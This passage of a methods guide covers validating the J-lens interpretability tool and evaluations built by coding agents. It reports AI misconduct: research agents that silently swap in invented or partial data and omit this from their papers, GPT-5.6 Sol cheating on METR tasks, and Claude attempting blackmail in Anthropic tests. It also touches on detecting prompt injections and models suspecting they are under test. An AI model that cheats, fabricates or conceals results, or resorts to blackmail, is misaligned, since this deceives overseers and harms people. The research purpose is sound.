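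In another test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals or number words in sentences such as "The capital of France is". At normal strength, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Success depended on the kind of concept. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the number-word swaps did. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector, as the formula predicts. The model may still use the number concepts but store them along other directions, so a failed swap is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

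These edits all rely on J-lens vectors. To find out how much of the model's own representation those vectors capture, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied that intermediate in different ways. They then split this direction into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder.

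On 90 two-hop prompts, swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent. When the researchers swapped the remainder but clamped the intermediate's J-lens coordinates to their original values, the success rate fell to 6 percent, so most of the remainder's effect had also gone through the J-lens directions.

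### Swapping the answer instead

Even a successful swap on a multihop question may not show that the model used the intermediate concept. The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" some of the vector for "6". Swapping the animal vectors would then change the answer directly. To test for this, the experimenter also swaps "8" for "6" and compares the two swaps layer by layer.

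To see why the comparison works, suppose the spider vector contains 0.2 of the "8" vector, the ant vector contains 0.2 of the "6" vector, and the activation has a spider coordinate of 5 and an ant coordinate of 0. Swapping the animals then also exchanges one unit of "8" for one unit of "6". The activation's spider component already contains that unit of "8", so swapping the numbers makes the same exchange at the same layer. If this hidden number component explained the whole effect of the animal swap, the number swap would start working just as early and work about as well.

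Gurnee and colleagues found the 17 percent lead for the intermediate swap on Sonnet 4.5 by applying both swaps over different ranges of layers and measuring how much each changed the model's preference for the new answer. They conclude that the model represents and uses the intermediate before it computes the answer.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda also notes that swapping the intermediate was much more effective in the middle layers than swapping the answer. This counts against the explanation that the results come from how the vectors for pairs such as France and Paris are related, whether they differ by a "capital city" direction or just have a fairly high cosine similarity.

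The control matters because it can fail, as it did on Qwen 3.6 27B. A failure is inconclusive because the model may still use the intermediate. The Sonnet result is a median over successful trials, so it doesn't establish the order of steps for every question. Plotting both swaps by layer for each question would show which questions support the claim.

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because the experimenter can replace different intermediate results with the same number. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model can calculate 21, then 42, then 49. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the swaps only pushed the model to say the inserted number, both would have produced 63. Replacing 4 or 17 with another number had almost no effect, although "seventeen" was among the decoded concepts. The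 first addition therefore seems to happen outside the J-lens directions.

Gurnee and colleagues also edited the intermediate values in this sum in Opus 4.5 without using J-lens vectors. They averaged activations over many sums with the same intermediate value, then added the difference between two such averages at one layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer at around depth 71 (out of 100), replacing 42 at around 79, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers. The J-lens had shown the three numbers at matching depths. Nanda considers this agreement good evidence because it rules out many errors the lens itself could introduce.

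### Choosing a control direction

Any edit can change an output, so an experimenter also has to edit directions that should not have the predicted effect. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared several such directions on Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They gave it prompts containing false statements, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" In 25 cases, the model accepted the falsehood although the true word was in the J-lens's top ten. The researchers removed one direction at all positions in layers 19 to 29 of 32 and let the model answer again.

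| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Random | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| True word | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Two people judged the answers for the false word and the random direction, without knowing which direction had been removed. A program searched for the true word in the answers for the other two controls. Removing the false word also made three answers worse.

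The difference between 11 and 0 is unlikely to be chance, but the controls are weaker than they appear. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically holds about 1/64 of an activation's length, so removing it is usually a much smaller edit than removing a concept that is present. Davide and Collovà answer this objection with the true-word control, which changed 12 outputs and corrected none. But removing the true word makes it hard for the model to output that word, so this control had little chance of correcting an answer.

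They had shown this themselves in a check on 116 prompts that the model answered correctly. Removing the true word's direction made the word disappear from 99 answers, compared with 3 for a random direction. One answer became "The Mona Lisa was painted by an Italian artist named Italian painter". This is good evidence that the code removes what it should, but it suggests another explanation for the 11 corrections. The edit may have stopped the model from saying the false word, leaving the true one as the next best choice.

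The plain unembedding direction, which the logit lens uses, worked about as well as the J-lens direction. By the automatic count, it restored the true word in 12 cases, compared with 13 for the J-lens direction. This also fits the simpler explanation. A better control would be to remove another plausible wrong word, such as "Madrid" in the question about France. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar control in their test of avoiding a concept, and found that an edit of equal size along the vector of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

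Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe to tell true premises from false ones. The probe was 77 percent accurate at layer 10, but removing the probe's direction changed only three outputs and restored none of the 25 true answers. They conclude that a model can contain decodable information without using it to produce its answer. The conclusion is plausible, but they removed the direction only in layers 19 to 29, where the probe was about 61 percent accurate. The model could have used the information at layer 10 and passed the result on in another form.

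### Swapping France for China

A swap should also leave other concepts unchanged. *JLence* swapped France for China in the middle layers of three models and checked whether the capital, language, continent and currency changed together. As a control, it applied the same swap to a prompt about Germany's capital, where the answer should have stayed Berlin.

| Model | Continent of France | Capital of Germany | Control |
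|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Europe 0.70 → Asia 0.70 | Berlin 0.48 → 0.008 | Failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Europe 0.88 → Asia 0.90 | Beijing stayed at about 0.005 | Held |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Europe → Asia 0.96 | Berlin 0.58 → Beijing 0.72 | Failed |

The numbers are the model's probabilities for each word. Without the Germany prompt, the Gemma result would have looked like the best of the three. The developer instead describes the Gemma edit as turning any European country into China.

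Overlapping vectors can produce this failure. Suppose the vectors for France and China are perpendicular. Because the vectors for European countries are similar, an activation about Germany might have a coordinate of 0.6 on France and 0.2 on China. Swapping the coordinates then moves 0.4 units from France to China, even though the question had nothing to do with France. Measuring these coordinates on the control prompt before the swap would show how large the problem is likely to be.

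The results don't show that swaps are more selective in larger models, since the control held at 7 billion parameters and failed at 9 billion. But the models come from different families, and the developer edited 11 layers in the Qwen models and 16 in Gemma, so size wasn't the only difference.

### Removing many concepts at once

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether J-lens directions matter more for reasoning than for routine tasks. At each token position, they removed the 10 most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was likely to output next. When they did this over the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification was essentially unchanged. Performance on maths problems fell much less when Claude could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly.

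*JLence* did not reproduce this selectivity. In Gemma-2-9b-it, the developer compared removing 40 fixed directions that summarised the J-lens vectors with removing 40 random directions. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6 percent without the J-lens directions and by 31.8 percent without the random ones. On routine tasks, it fell by 17.4 percent and 42.9 percent respectively. The 35.6 percent drop alone might have led an experimenter to conclude that the model reasons along J-lens directions.

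The developer suggests that the effect may require much larger models and gradient pursuit, the paper's original method for approximating an activation with a small set of J-lens vectors. Gradient pursuit is unlikely to explain the difference, because the paper describes this ablation as removing the most active vectors, without that decomposition. The use of 40 fixed directions may matter more. J-lens vectors usually span the whole residual stream, so a fixed set can miss the ones that are active on a particular question. But reasoning also did not collapse when the developer removed the most active vectors separately for each input in the Qwen models.

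Model size is a more plausible explanation. When Gurnee and colleagues used a similar ablation to study how Claude describes its experiences, Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before the content of its descriptions changed, while the larger Claude models stayed coherent. This supports the idea that J-lens directions are more specialised in larger models, although nobody has published the same test on open models of increasing size.

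The two projects also got different results when they swapped Spanish for French. Continuations stayed in Spanish in Claude but switched to French in the models that *JLence* tested. Gurnee and colleagues edited only the question's tokens, so the model could still read unmodified Spanish in the passage. A replication has to restrict the edit in the same way for its result to count against theirs.

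### Activations outside the usual range

An edited activation may be unlike anything the model produces by itself, in which case the model's behaviour after the edit is weak evidence of how it normally works. Swapping vectors of equal length preserves the activation's length, as in the example above, where (3.6, 0.8) and (2.8, 2.4) both have length 3.69. But the activation may still contain an unusual combination of contents. Most of the variance in Claude's representation of an intermediate lies outside the J-lens directions, so after a swap the activation may represent Neptune along those directions and still hold traces of Mars elsewhere.

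Errors in the vectors make this worse. Nanda expects an ablation to remove only part of a concept, because the J-lens vector approximates the model's own direction. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.8, removing the J-lens component removes 64 percent (0.8²) of the concept. Negative steering can remove the remaining 36 percent, but it also pushes the activation further along the J-lens vector's error.

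Nanda's team had this problem with a group of Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean", which appeared in Qwen's J-lens on ambiguous sentences. Ablating the tokens had little effect. Strong negative steering made Qwen miss more puns, rhymes and wordplay, even though the team chose the largest strength at which the text was still coherent and scored only coherent, relevant replies. Nanda calls this decent evidence that the tokens play a causal role, but says it is hard to rule out that the steering is just damaging the model.

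To check an edit, researchers can compare it with others of the same size and measure performance on unrelated tasks. They can also replace the activation's component along the concept direction with its value from a real prompt about Neptune, which at least keeps that component within its normal range.

### Dormant pathways

An edit may change the answer exactly as predicted but work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion in 2023. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for Mars and −1 for Neptune, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on all ordinary prompts, but a later layer would make the model answer "blue" if it were negative.

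A researcher looks for the planet along the direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The Mars activation (1, 0) has a component of 1/√2 along *v*, and the Neptune activation (−1, 0) has −1/√2, so *v* separates the planets perfectly. Giving the Mars activation Neptune's component produces

$$(1,\,0) - \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,\,-1)$$

The second number is now negative and the model outputs "blue". The direction is decodable and the edit works, but on ordinary prompts the model uses neither number to choose a color.

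Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions reported in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The danger is greatest when a researcher trains a direction to change the answers on the test questions. J-lens vectors are less at risk because they come from unrelated text, but a dimension that matters in that text could still be dormant on a particular question. The clamping experiment on Claude is evidence against this explanation. When the researchers edited the remainder, the model's later layers changed the J-lens coordinates in response, and blocking that change removed most of the edit's effect. A dormant pathway would not normally respond this way.

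### Changing only what the model says

Steering towards a word may simply make the model more likely to say it. This objection is weak for the spider test, where the swap inserted "ant" and the model answered "6", and for one of the poetry tests. Claude had planned to end a line with "fight", and swapping this for "light" also changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning" to suit the new ending.

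The objection is stronger when the model writes a long reply. Nanda raises it about Anthropic's experiments in which Claude became more willing to attempt blackmail after concepts related to evaluation were removed. The edit may only have stopped Claude from writing that the situation looked like a test. Without that sentence, Claude might have behaved differently even if its initial assessment was unchanged. Nanda still expects some real effect, because in the unedited runs Claude never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

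A direct check is to leave the activations alone and ban the same words from the output. If behaviour changes as much as it did after the ablation, the experiment gives no reason to think the internal concept mattered beyond the words it produced. The same check could be applied to the Minerva experiment, where banning "London" from the output might restore "Paris" just as often.

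## Reading sample outputs

Scores such as pass@k summarise lists of words that anyone can read. Reading a few dozen of these lists takes about an hour and can reveal faults that don't show up in an average, if the printout includes enough information to judge each item.

### What to print

The table shows a useful printout for one item, with invented readouts from a 36-layer model. The prompt, with slashes between tokens and a dot for each leading space, is `The / ·color / ·of / ·the / ·planet / ·fourth / ·from / ·the / ·Sun / ·is`. The lens reads position 9 (`·is`), counting from 0. The model answers "red" with probability 0.71.

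| Layer | J-lens, top four | Rank of "Mars" | Logit lens, top four | Rank of "Mars" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | color, hue, planet, colour | 41 | ific, umm, older, the | 18,200 |
| 20 | Mars, planet, Martian, color | 1 | planet, ern, color, orbit | 230 |
| 28 | red, Mars, reddish, orange | 2 | red, Mars, orange, the | 2 |
| 35 | red, called, a, the | 85 | red, called, a, the | 85 |

Printing the tokens separately shows where the lens is reading. Chat models add marker tokens after the user's question, so code that reads "the last token" may read a line break instead of "is". Off-by-one errors are also easy to make. To show what led to "red", the lens has to read at "is", one position earlier.

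Printing several layers makes it harder to choose a flattering one. The rank shows how close a missing word came to making the list, and the model's answer shows whether it could do the task. The logit lens column shows how much *J* contributed. In this example, it contributed a clear "Mars" at layer 20. Tokens in other scripts need a translation beside them. A reader who skipped the Chinese in Qwen's lists would have missed the tokens meaning "what does this mean" that Nanda's team found.

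The interactive viewer in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows the top token at every position and layer, and a heatmap of the ranks of words the user pins. One example asks Claude to count to five and introspect deeply. While Claude counts, the J-lens shows "halfway" and "done", then the next token in the last few layers. The viewer is good for exploring, but if a user pins words after browsing the lists, the heatmap will look impressive because those words were chosen for their high ranks.

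### Which items to read

Only a random sample represents the whole set. If a fault affects one item in ten, 20 random items will include at least one example 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Finding no faults in 20 items is weak evidence that faults are rare, because the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

Other groups of items are better for finding particular faults. The ten best may reveal prompts that contain the target or lists that repeat the prompt. The ten worst often reveal errors in the answer key, such as listing "Mars" without a leading space when the lens shows the token with one. Items on which the J-lens and the logit lens disagree show what *J* adds or loses.

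Anyone who publishes hand-picked examples should also show some random ones. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses four hand-picked cases to illustrate its method for explaining model behaviour, and links to 20 randomly selected ones so readers can see how typical the four are.

It helps to have a program count the distinct top tokens across all items before reading any outputs. A hundred questions with a hundred different intermediates should produce many different lists of top tokens.

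### The failed replication on GPT-2

This count exposed a false success in the failed replication on GPT-2. The developer fitted a J-lens on 30 sequences, tested it on 60 other prompts, and mainly measured the median rank that each lens gave to the model's own top next token. On GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The J-lens's median rank was in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two. The logit lens's median rank was between 1 and 43 at every layer tested.

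The developer also measured how well the lenses at layer 9 predicted the tokens one to five places ahead. The J-lens did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats. If these are differences in log-probability, the J-lens typically gave the right token a probability thousands of times smaller.

Neither fitting the lens on 150 sequences nor skipping early positions changed the result. The developer then kept only the largest entries of *J* and set the rest to zero. With 1 percent of the entries left, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers.

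The lists showed that this success was meaningless. Only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries of *J* belonged to two coordinates that other researchers had already found to have abnormally large values in GPT-2.

A simplified case shows how this can produce nearly constant lists. Suppose all the surviving entries multiply a single coordinate $h_a$ of the activation, and *c* is the column of *J* that contains them. Then

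$$Jh = h_a\,c$$

The final normalisation removes overall scale, so all prompts where $h_a$ has the same sign get the same list. With two coordinates, the list can also depend on the ratio between them, but it still can't vary much.

An unchanging list of filler tokens can score well because the next token is often filler. The logit lens's median rank was never worse than 43, so the filler list's median rank must have been better than 43 at seven layers. The same list would have failed a test with known intermediates, where the right answer is never a comma.

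### The output bias and common words

Common tokens also have an advantage in the ordinary lenses. GPT-2's final normalisation rescales the activation to a vector $\hat{x}$, multiplies each coordinate by a gain *g* and adds a constant vector *b*. If $u_w$ is the unembedding row for token *w*, its score is

$$s_w = u_w\cdot(g\odot\hat{x}) + u_w\cdot b$$

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. The second term doesn't depend on the activation, so each token gets the same bonus or penalty on every prompt. If the bonus is 5 for a comma and 1 for "Mars", and the activation contributes 1 and 4, the comma wins by 6 to 5 although the activation favours "Mars".

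In the GPT-2 replication, this bias had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency, measured on a sample of 300,000 tokens, so log frequency accounts for about 43 percent of the variance in the bias. Subtracting the bias made both lenses much worse at predicting the next token. At layer 0, the logit lens's median rank went from 43 to 910 and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a random ordering would give a median rank of about 25,000. Without the bias, the J-lens did worse than chance at layer 0, presumably because it favoured rare tokens and most next tokens are common. Its original rank of 2,759 was therefore not evidence that it had read anything from the activation. But the bias doesn't explain why the J-lens lost, because the J-lens still lost at all 11 layers after the correction.

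Many newer models, including Qwen and Gemma, have no constant vector in the final normalisation, but some words may still score highly on almost every prompt. A more general correction is to subtract each token's average score at the same layer over many unrelated prompts, which lowers the scores of these words and leaves those specific to the prompt. This bias towards certain words is part of the model's real output, so the corrected scores will no longer match the model's own at the last layer. The correction is therefore useful for finding intermediates, but code tests should use the uncorrected scores.

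### How much the GPT-2 result establishes

The replication is good evidence that the J-lens predicts GPT-2's next token worse than the logit lens does. The developer also concludes that the J-lens doesn't work on GPT-2 small or medium, but next-token agreement is the wrong test of a lens meant to find hidden intermediates. The poor results one to five tokens ahead are a bigger problem for the method, though those tokens aren't hidden intermediates either.

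The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. In *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens, nostalgebraist reports that GPT's intermediate predictions gradually converge on the final one and often get close long before the last layer. This leaves *J* with less mismatch to correct. On GPT-Neo, another family of small models, the logit lens gives very unlikely tokens before the last layer, so a comparison there would better test whether *J* corrects the mismatch.

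The evidence on model size is weaker than the developer suggests. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the J-lens reportedly won at one of 23 layers, with a rank of 221 against 220. Lower ranks are better, so these numbers would make it a loss. The J-lens's deficit on future tokens was smaller at every distance on the medium model than on the small one, although the developer reports that it grew with model size. The deficit did grow with distance. On the medium model it was 4.97 nats one token ahead and about 7.2 nats at three to five tokens, compared with 8 to 9 on the small model.

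Besides a test on known intermediates, reading the ordinary J-lens's lists would help. How to interpret a next token at rank 3,000 depends on whether related concepts fill the top ten or the list is all fragments.

Reading sample outputs can also show that a score is too low. On Qwen 3.6 27B, the association lists contained relevant words that earned no credit because the answer key accepted only one word.

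### The ease of finding patterns

People are good at finding a theme in ten words, especially when they already know the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-lens's top tokens usually make sense in the middle layers, but that they can't interpret the tokens at some positions and layers. The cause could be noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content the researchers don't recognise. They haven't measured how often this happens. If a reader dismisses the lists they can't interpret as noise and counts the sensible ones as successes, no output can count against the lens. The reader should report how many lists in the random sample made no sense.

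Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how convincing a false pattern can be. They found the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events or opening dates. In novels, the top sentences were about people taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

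The researchers then read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw. Two people judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

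A single reader therefore found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Readers varied widely, with one finding an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6. Although nobody trained the random directions to represent anything, they seemed as meaningful as the neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to readers' imagination and partly to BERT's geometry. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out a different cluster in each. But some patterns held across datasets. For 1.9 percent of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency changed steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce.

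The J-lens is less exposed to this problem because its labels come from the vocabulary, not from someone's summary of examples. But a reader can still make the same error when interpreting the words. If the lens outputs "fake" on transcripts of safety tests, it might mean that the model suspects a test. Running the lens on fiction, product reviews and code with placeholder data would show whether "fake" also appears there.

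### Writing predictions first

Before looking at the outputs, a reader should list the words that would support the claim and those that would count against it. For the planet prompt, "Mars" and "Martian" would support the claim that the lens shows the intermediate, while "planet", "orbit" and "Jupiter" would suggest that it shows only the topic. A surprising word can still suggest a hypothesis to test on new prompts.

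When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to copy a sentence without thinking about a certain concept, "damn" and words beginning with "fail" appeared in the J-lens. They counted these words across 40 concepts, both in Claude and in the model before post-training. With this instruction, "damn" appeared in the top five on 93 percent of the post-trained model's trials, and words beginning with "fail" on 82 percent. Before post-training, the figures were 17 and 30 percent.

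The words are clearly not random, but their meaning is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret them as signs that Claude is monitoring its own thinking. They acknowledge they haven't shown that the words come from failing to suppress the concept, since the instruction itself might produce them. Comparing trials in which the concept appeared in the J-lens with trials in which it didn't would help separate the two explanations.

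### Matching outputs to prompts

Another way to test whether lists are informative is to shuffle them and ask someone to match each one to its prompt. With *N* prompts and one list each, a random matching pairs each prompt correctly with probability 1/*N*, so the expected number of correct matches is

$$N\cdot\frac{1}{N}=1$$

however many prompts there are. With ten prompts, a guesser gets four or more right only about 2 percent of the time. The filler lists from GPT-2 would have failed this test, because no one could tell them apart.

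The prompts need to be similar, or the test will be too easy. A reader can match "planet" to a question about planets even if the lens only repeats the prompt. The experimenter can instead use ten questions of the form "The continent of the country where paella originated is", five with the answer Europe and five with the answer Asia, and remove from the lists every word that appears in the prompts or answers. To do well, the reader then needs words such as "Spain", or others specific to the dish. Repeating the test with the logit lens's lists gives a baseline.

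Success would show that the lists contain specific information and that the reader isn't inventing a connection after seeing the prompt. It wouldn't prove that the model used the country as a step, because the word "paella" alone may bring up "Spain", as with sushi and Japan.

### Using a language model as the reader

A long transcript can produce too many lists for a person to read. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suspects that putting the top ten tokens from every position and layer into a language model's context would be enough for the model to notice a hidden prompt injection (an instruction planted in the text the model reads). This would make large audits practical, but language models are good at finding a story that connects unrelated words.

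An experimenter can measure this tendency by mixing in lists with known labels. Some should come from the right prompt, some from unrelated prompts, and some should be just common words. Suppose that the reader accepts a share *t* of the relevant lists and a share *f* of the irrelevant ones. If it accepts a share *a* of the lists under test, the estimated share that are really relevant is

$$p=\frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

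If the reader accepts 90 percent of relevant lists, 20 percent of irrelevant lists and 55 percent of the test lists, the estimated share of test lists that are relevant is (0.55 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 50 percent. The calibration lists should be similar to the test lists, since error rates measured on easy cases won't apply to hard ones.

It is safer to have the language model name the concept from the list alone and compare its answer with the prompt afterwards. If the model is given the planet question first, it may count "March" or "rover" as a hit because the answer involves Mars.

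The reader also needs a baseline without access to the readouts. Karvonen and colleagues asked language models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour, then ran the edit to check. Some predictors could also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, all of which read activations. None of these did better than a predictor given only the transcript, and the result held for two target models and three families of predictor.

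The tools helped in some cases. In one, the autoencoder's description helped the predictor identify misleading parameter names as the cause of a coding error. But misleading or incomplete outputs cancelled these gains. The outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other. The predictor had to guess the connection from thousands of tokens of output.

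Karvonen and colleagues didn't test the J-lens, and most of the behaviours they studied were simpler than the ones auditors worry about. But a J-lens list also doesn't show how its words are related, so a language model that reads one has to supply the connection itself.

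## When a coding agent writes the implementation

According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a coding agent can build a J-lens from the original paper fairly well, but checking that it implemented the evaluations correctly is harder.

*The Model's Inner Stage* (Goltsev, 2026) describes writing a lens with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a couple of hundred lines of code. Fitting the lens on a single GPU took half an hour for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and almost five hours for one with 7 billion. When the smaller model was asked about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "France" reached second place in the lens's ranking at layer 9. The logit lens never gave "France" a probability above 0.9 percent.

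Agents can also do the engineering for much longer projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans had to fix only one technical problem, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

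The original authors nevertheless rejected both results, mainly because of poorly chosen data and experiments. Evaluating a lens consists largely of choosing data and experiments, which helps explain why agents find it harder than implementing the lens.

### Why a broken evaluation goes unnoticed

If an agent multiplies an activation by a matrix of the wrong size, the program stops with an error. But a scoring program with a mistake usually still prints a number, and nobody knows in advance what that number should be.

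For example, the program might join a lens's top ten words into one string and search it for the intermediate. On a question whose intermediate is "ant", the program would count "want", "giant" and "important" as hits. The lens's score would be too high, and someone who saw only the score would see nothing wrong.

Debugging tends to remove the mistakes that lower a score and leave those that raise it. An agent will probably look for a bug if its lens scores 4 percent, but write up the result if it scores 64 percent. If mistakes are equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the agent finds 90 percent of those that lower it but only 10 percent of those that raise it, nine in ten of the remaining mistakes will raise the score. Human researchers have the same bias, but they see more of the intermediate results than someone who reads an agent's final summary.

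### Unstated choices and stand-ins

When a paper leaves a detail unspecified, an agent usually picks an option and continues. All four of the Olmo developer's silent errors involved such conventions. Goltsev's code averages over all pairs of positions, unlike Anthropic's reference code. This did no harm because every text had 64 tokens, but it would have changed the lens if the texts had varied in length. Goltsev describes the averaging in the post, but an agent's summary may omit it.

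Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, found a case where an agent's undisclosed choice changed a reported result. They built MechEvalAgent, a group of agents that reviews interpretability research by running its code. They applied it to ten attempted replications of published findings by agents, ten agent projects on open questions, and ten projects written by people. One replication, on how a model predicts acronyms, reported a correlation of 0.66. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the full dataset gave 0.72. The agent wasn't trying to flatter its work, since the shortcut made the result look worse.

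The order in which a prompt lists metrics can affect which ones an agent reports. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a research project from idea to finished paper. The systems had to classify sequences of colored shapes, and the prompt gave two equally valid measures of accuracy. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When the color measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of its 40 runs. An agent evaluating a J-lens might similarly report pass@10 even though the instructions asked for the area under the curve.

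Agents may also replace something they can't load or run. In a project on how models represent uncertainty, Bai and colleagues found code that switched to GPT-2 Medium if the intended model failed to load. A J-lens program with such a fallback would return a working lens for the wrong model. If Anthropic's test prompts failed to download, an agent could write six sets of its own and give them the original names.

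To detect when agents substituted other data for the test set, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of its labels, which limited accuracy on the full set to about 80 or 70 percent. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit in one of 20 runs, scoring 71 percent, because it had tested on only part of the data. In another run it used data it had made up. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented data in five of 20 runs, four of which reported accuracies between 97 and 100 percent. Both Agent Laboratory papers from these runs failed to mention the change, as did some of the AI Scientist v2 papers. These systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

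### Questions, settings and repeated runs

An agent that writes test questions, or borrows them from a paper, may not check whether the model can answer them. Goltsev tried Anthropic's question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered with nonsense, and "spider" never ranked higher than 17,794th in the lens. A program that recorded only the rank would have counted this as a failure of the lens. An arithmetic question also failed, but the lens could not have shown 21 or 42, because Qwen splits numbers into digits and has no token for either. Goltsev noticed both problems by looking at the model's answers and the tokens.

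Results from the larger Qwen model show that the token position needs checking too. "France" no longer appeared at the end of the Eiffel Tower question, where the lens mostly showed "____", as if the model were predicting a fill-in-the-blank exercise. But "Paris" was readable over the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" from the middle layers on, and an agent that reads only the last token would miss it.

Small or hand-picked test sets were also a main weakness of the agents' work in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Both agents began with reasonable ideas but dropped them after small experiments on hand-picked or synthetic data. One tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's input data, and when they failed, it argued that the model's internals offered no useful signal. An agent that wrote ten questions about capitals to test the J-lens could conclude just as quickly that the lens doesn't work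 on a certain model.

The agent may also tune the lens on the test set by running the same questions after every change of settings and keeping whichever settings score best. This can happen during ordinary debugging, even if no step is labeled as tuning in the log.

Luo and colleagues measured how strongly test results influence which experiment a system selects. For each of 20 projects, they ranked five candidate experiments by their training and validation results. In the control condition, the test results followed the same ranking. They then reversed the order of the test results and changed nothing else. The table gives the share of 200 trials in which each system picked the candidate with the best or the worst training and validation results.

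| System | Candidate picked | Control | Test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0% | 49% |

This happened because both systems were designed so that the component choosing between experiments could see the test results. The simplest remedy is to remove its access to those results.

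Reporting the best of several runs inflates the score even if the agent changes no settings. Suppose a lens finds the intermediate on half of all suitable questions. An agent writes 20 sets of 40 questions, tests the lens on each set, and reports the best score. The standard error for one set is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 7.9 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the reported score will average about 65 percent.

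An agent may also cheat. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR tried to estimate how long a human would need for the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

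| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Leaving out the suspicious attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95 percent interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Someone evaluating an agent-built lens should therefore decide before the first run how to treat a score the agent got by breaking the rules. METR also believes that the wording of a task affects how often models cheat, so it may help to tell the agent that a failed replication is acceptable.

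### Tests that repeat the mistake

An agent that misunderstands the method will often write the same misunderstanding into its tests. Suppose that the rest of a tiny network multiplies an activation by

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

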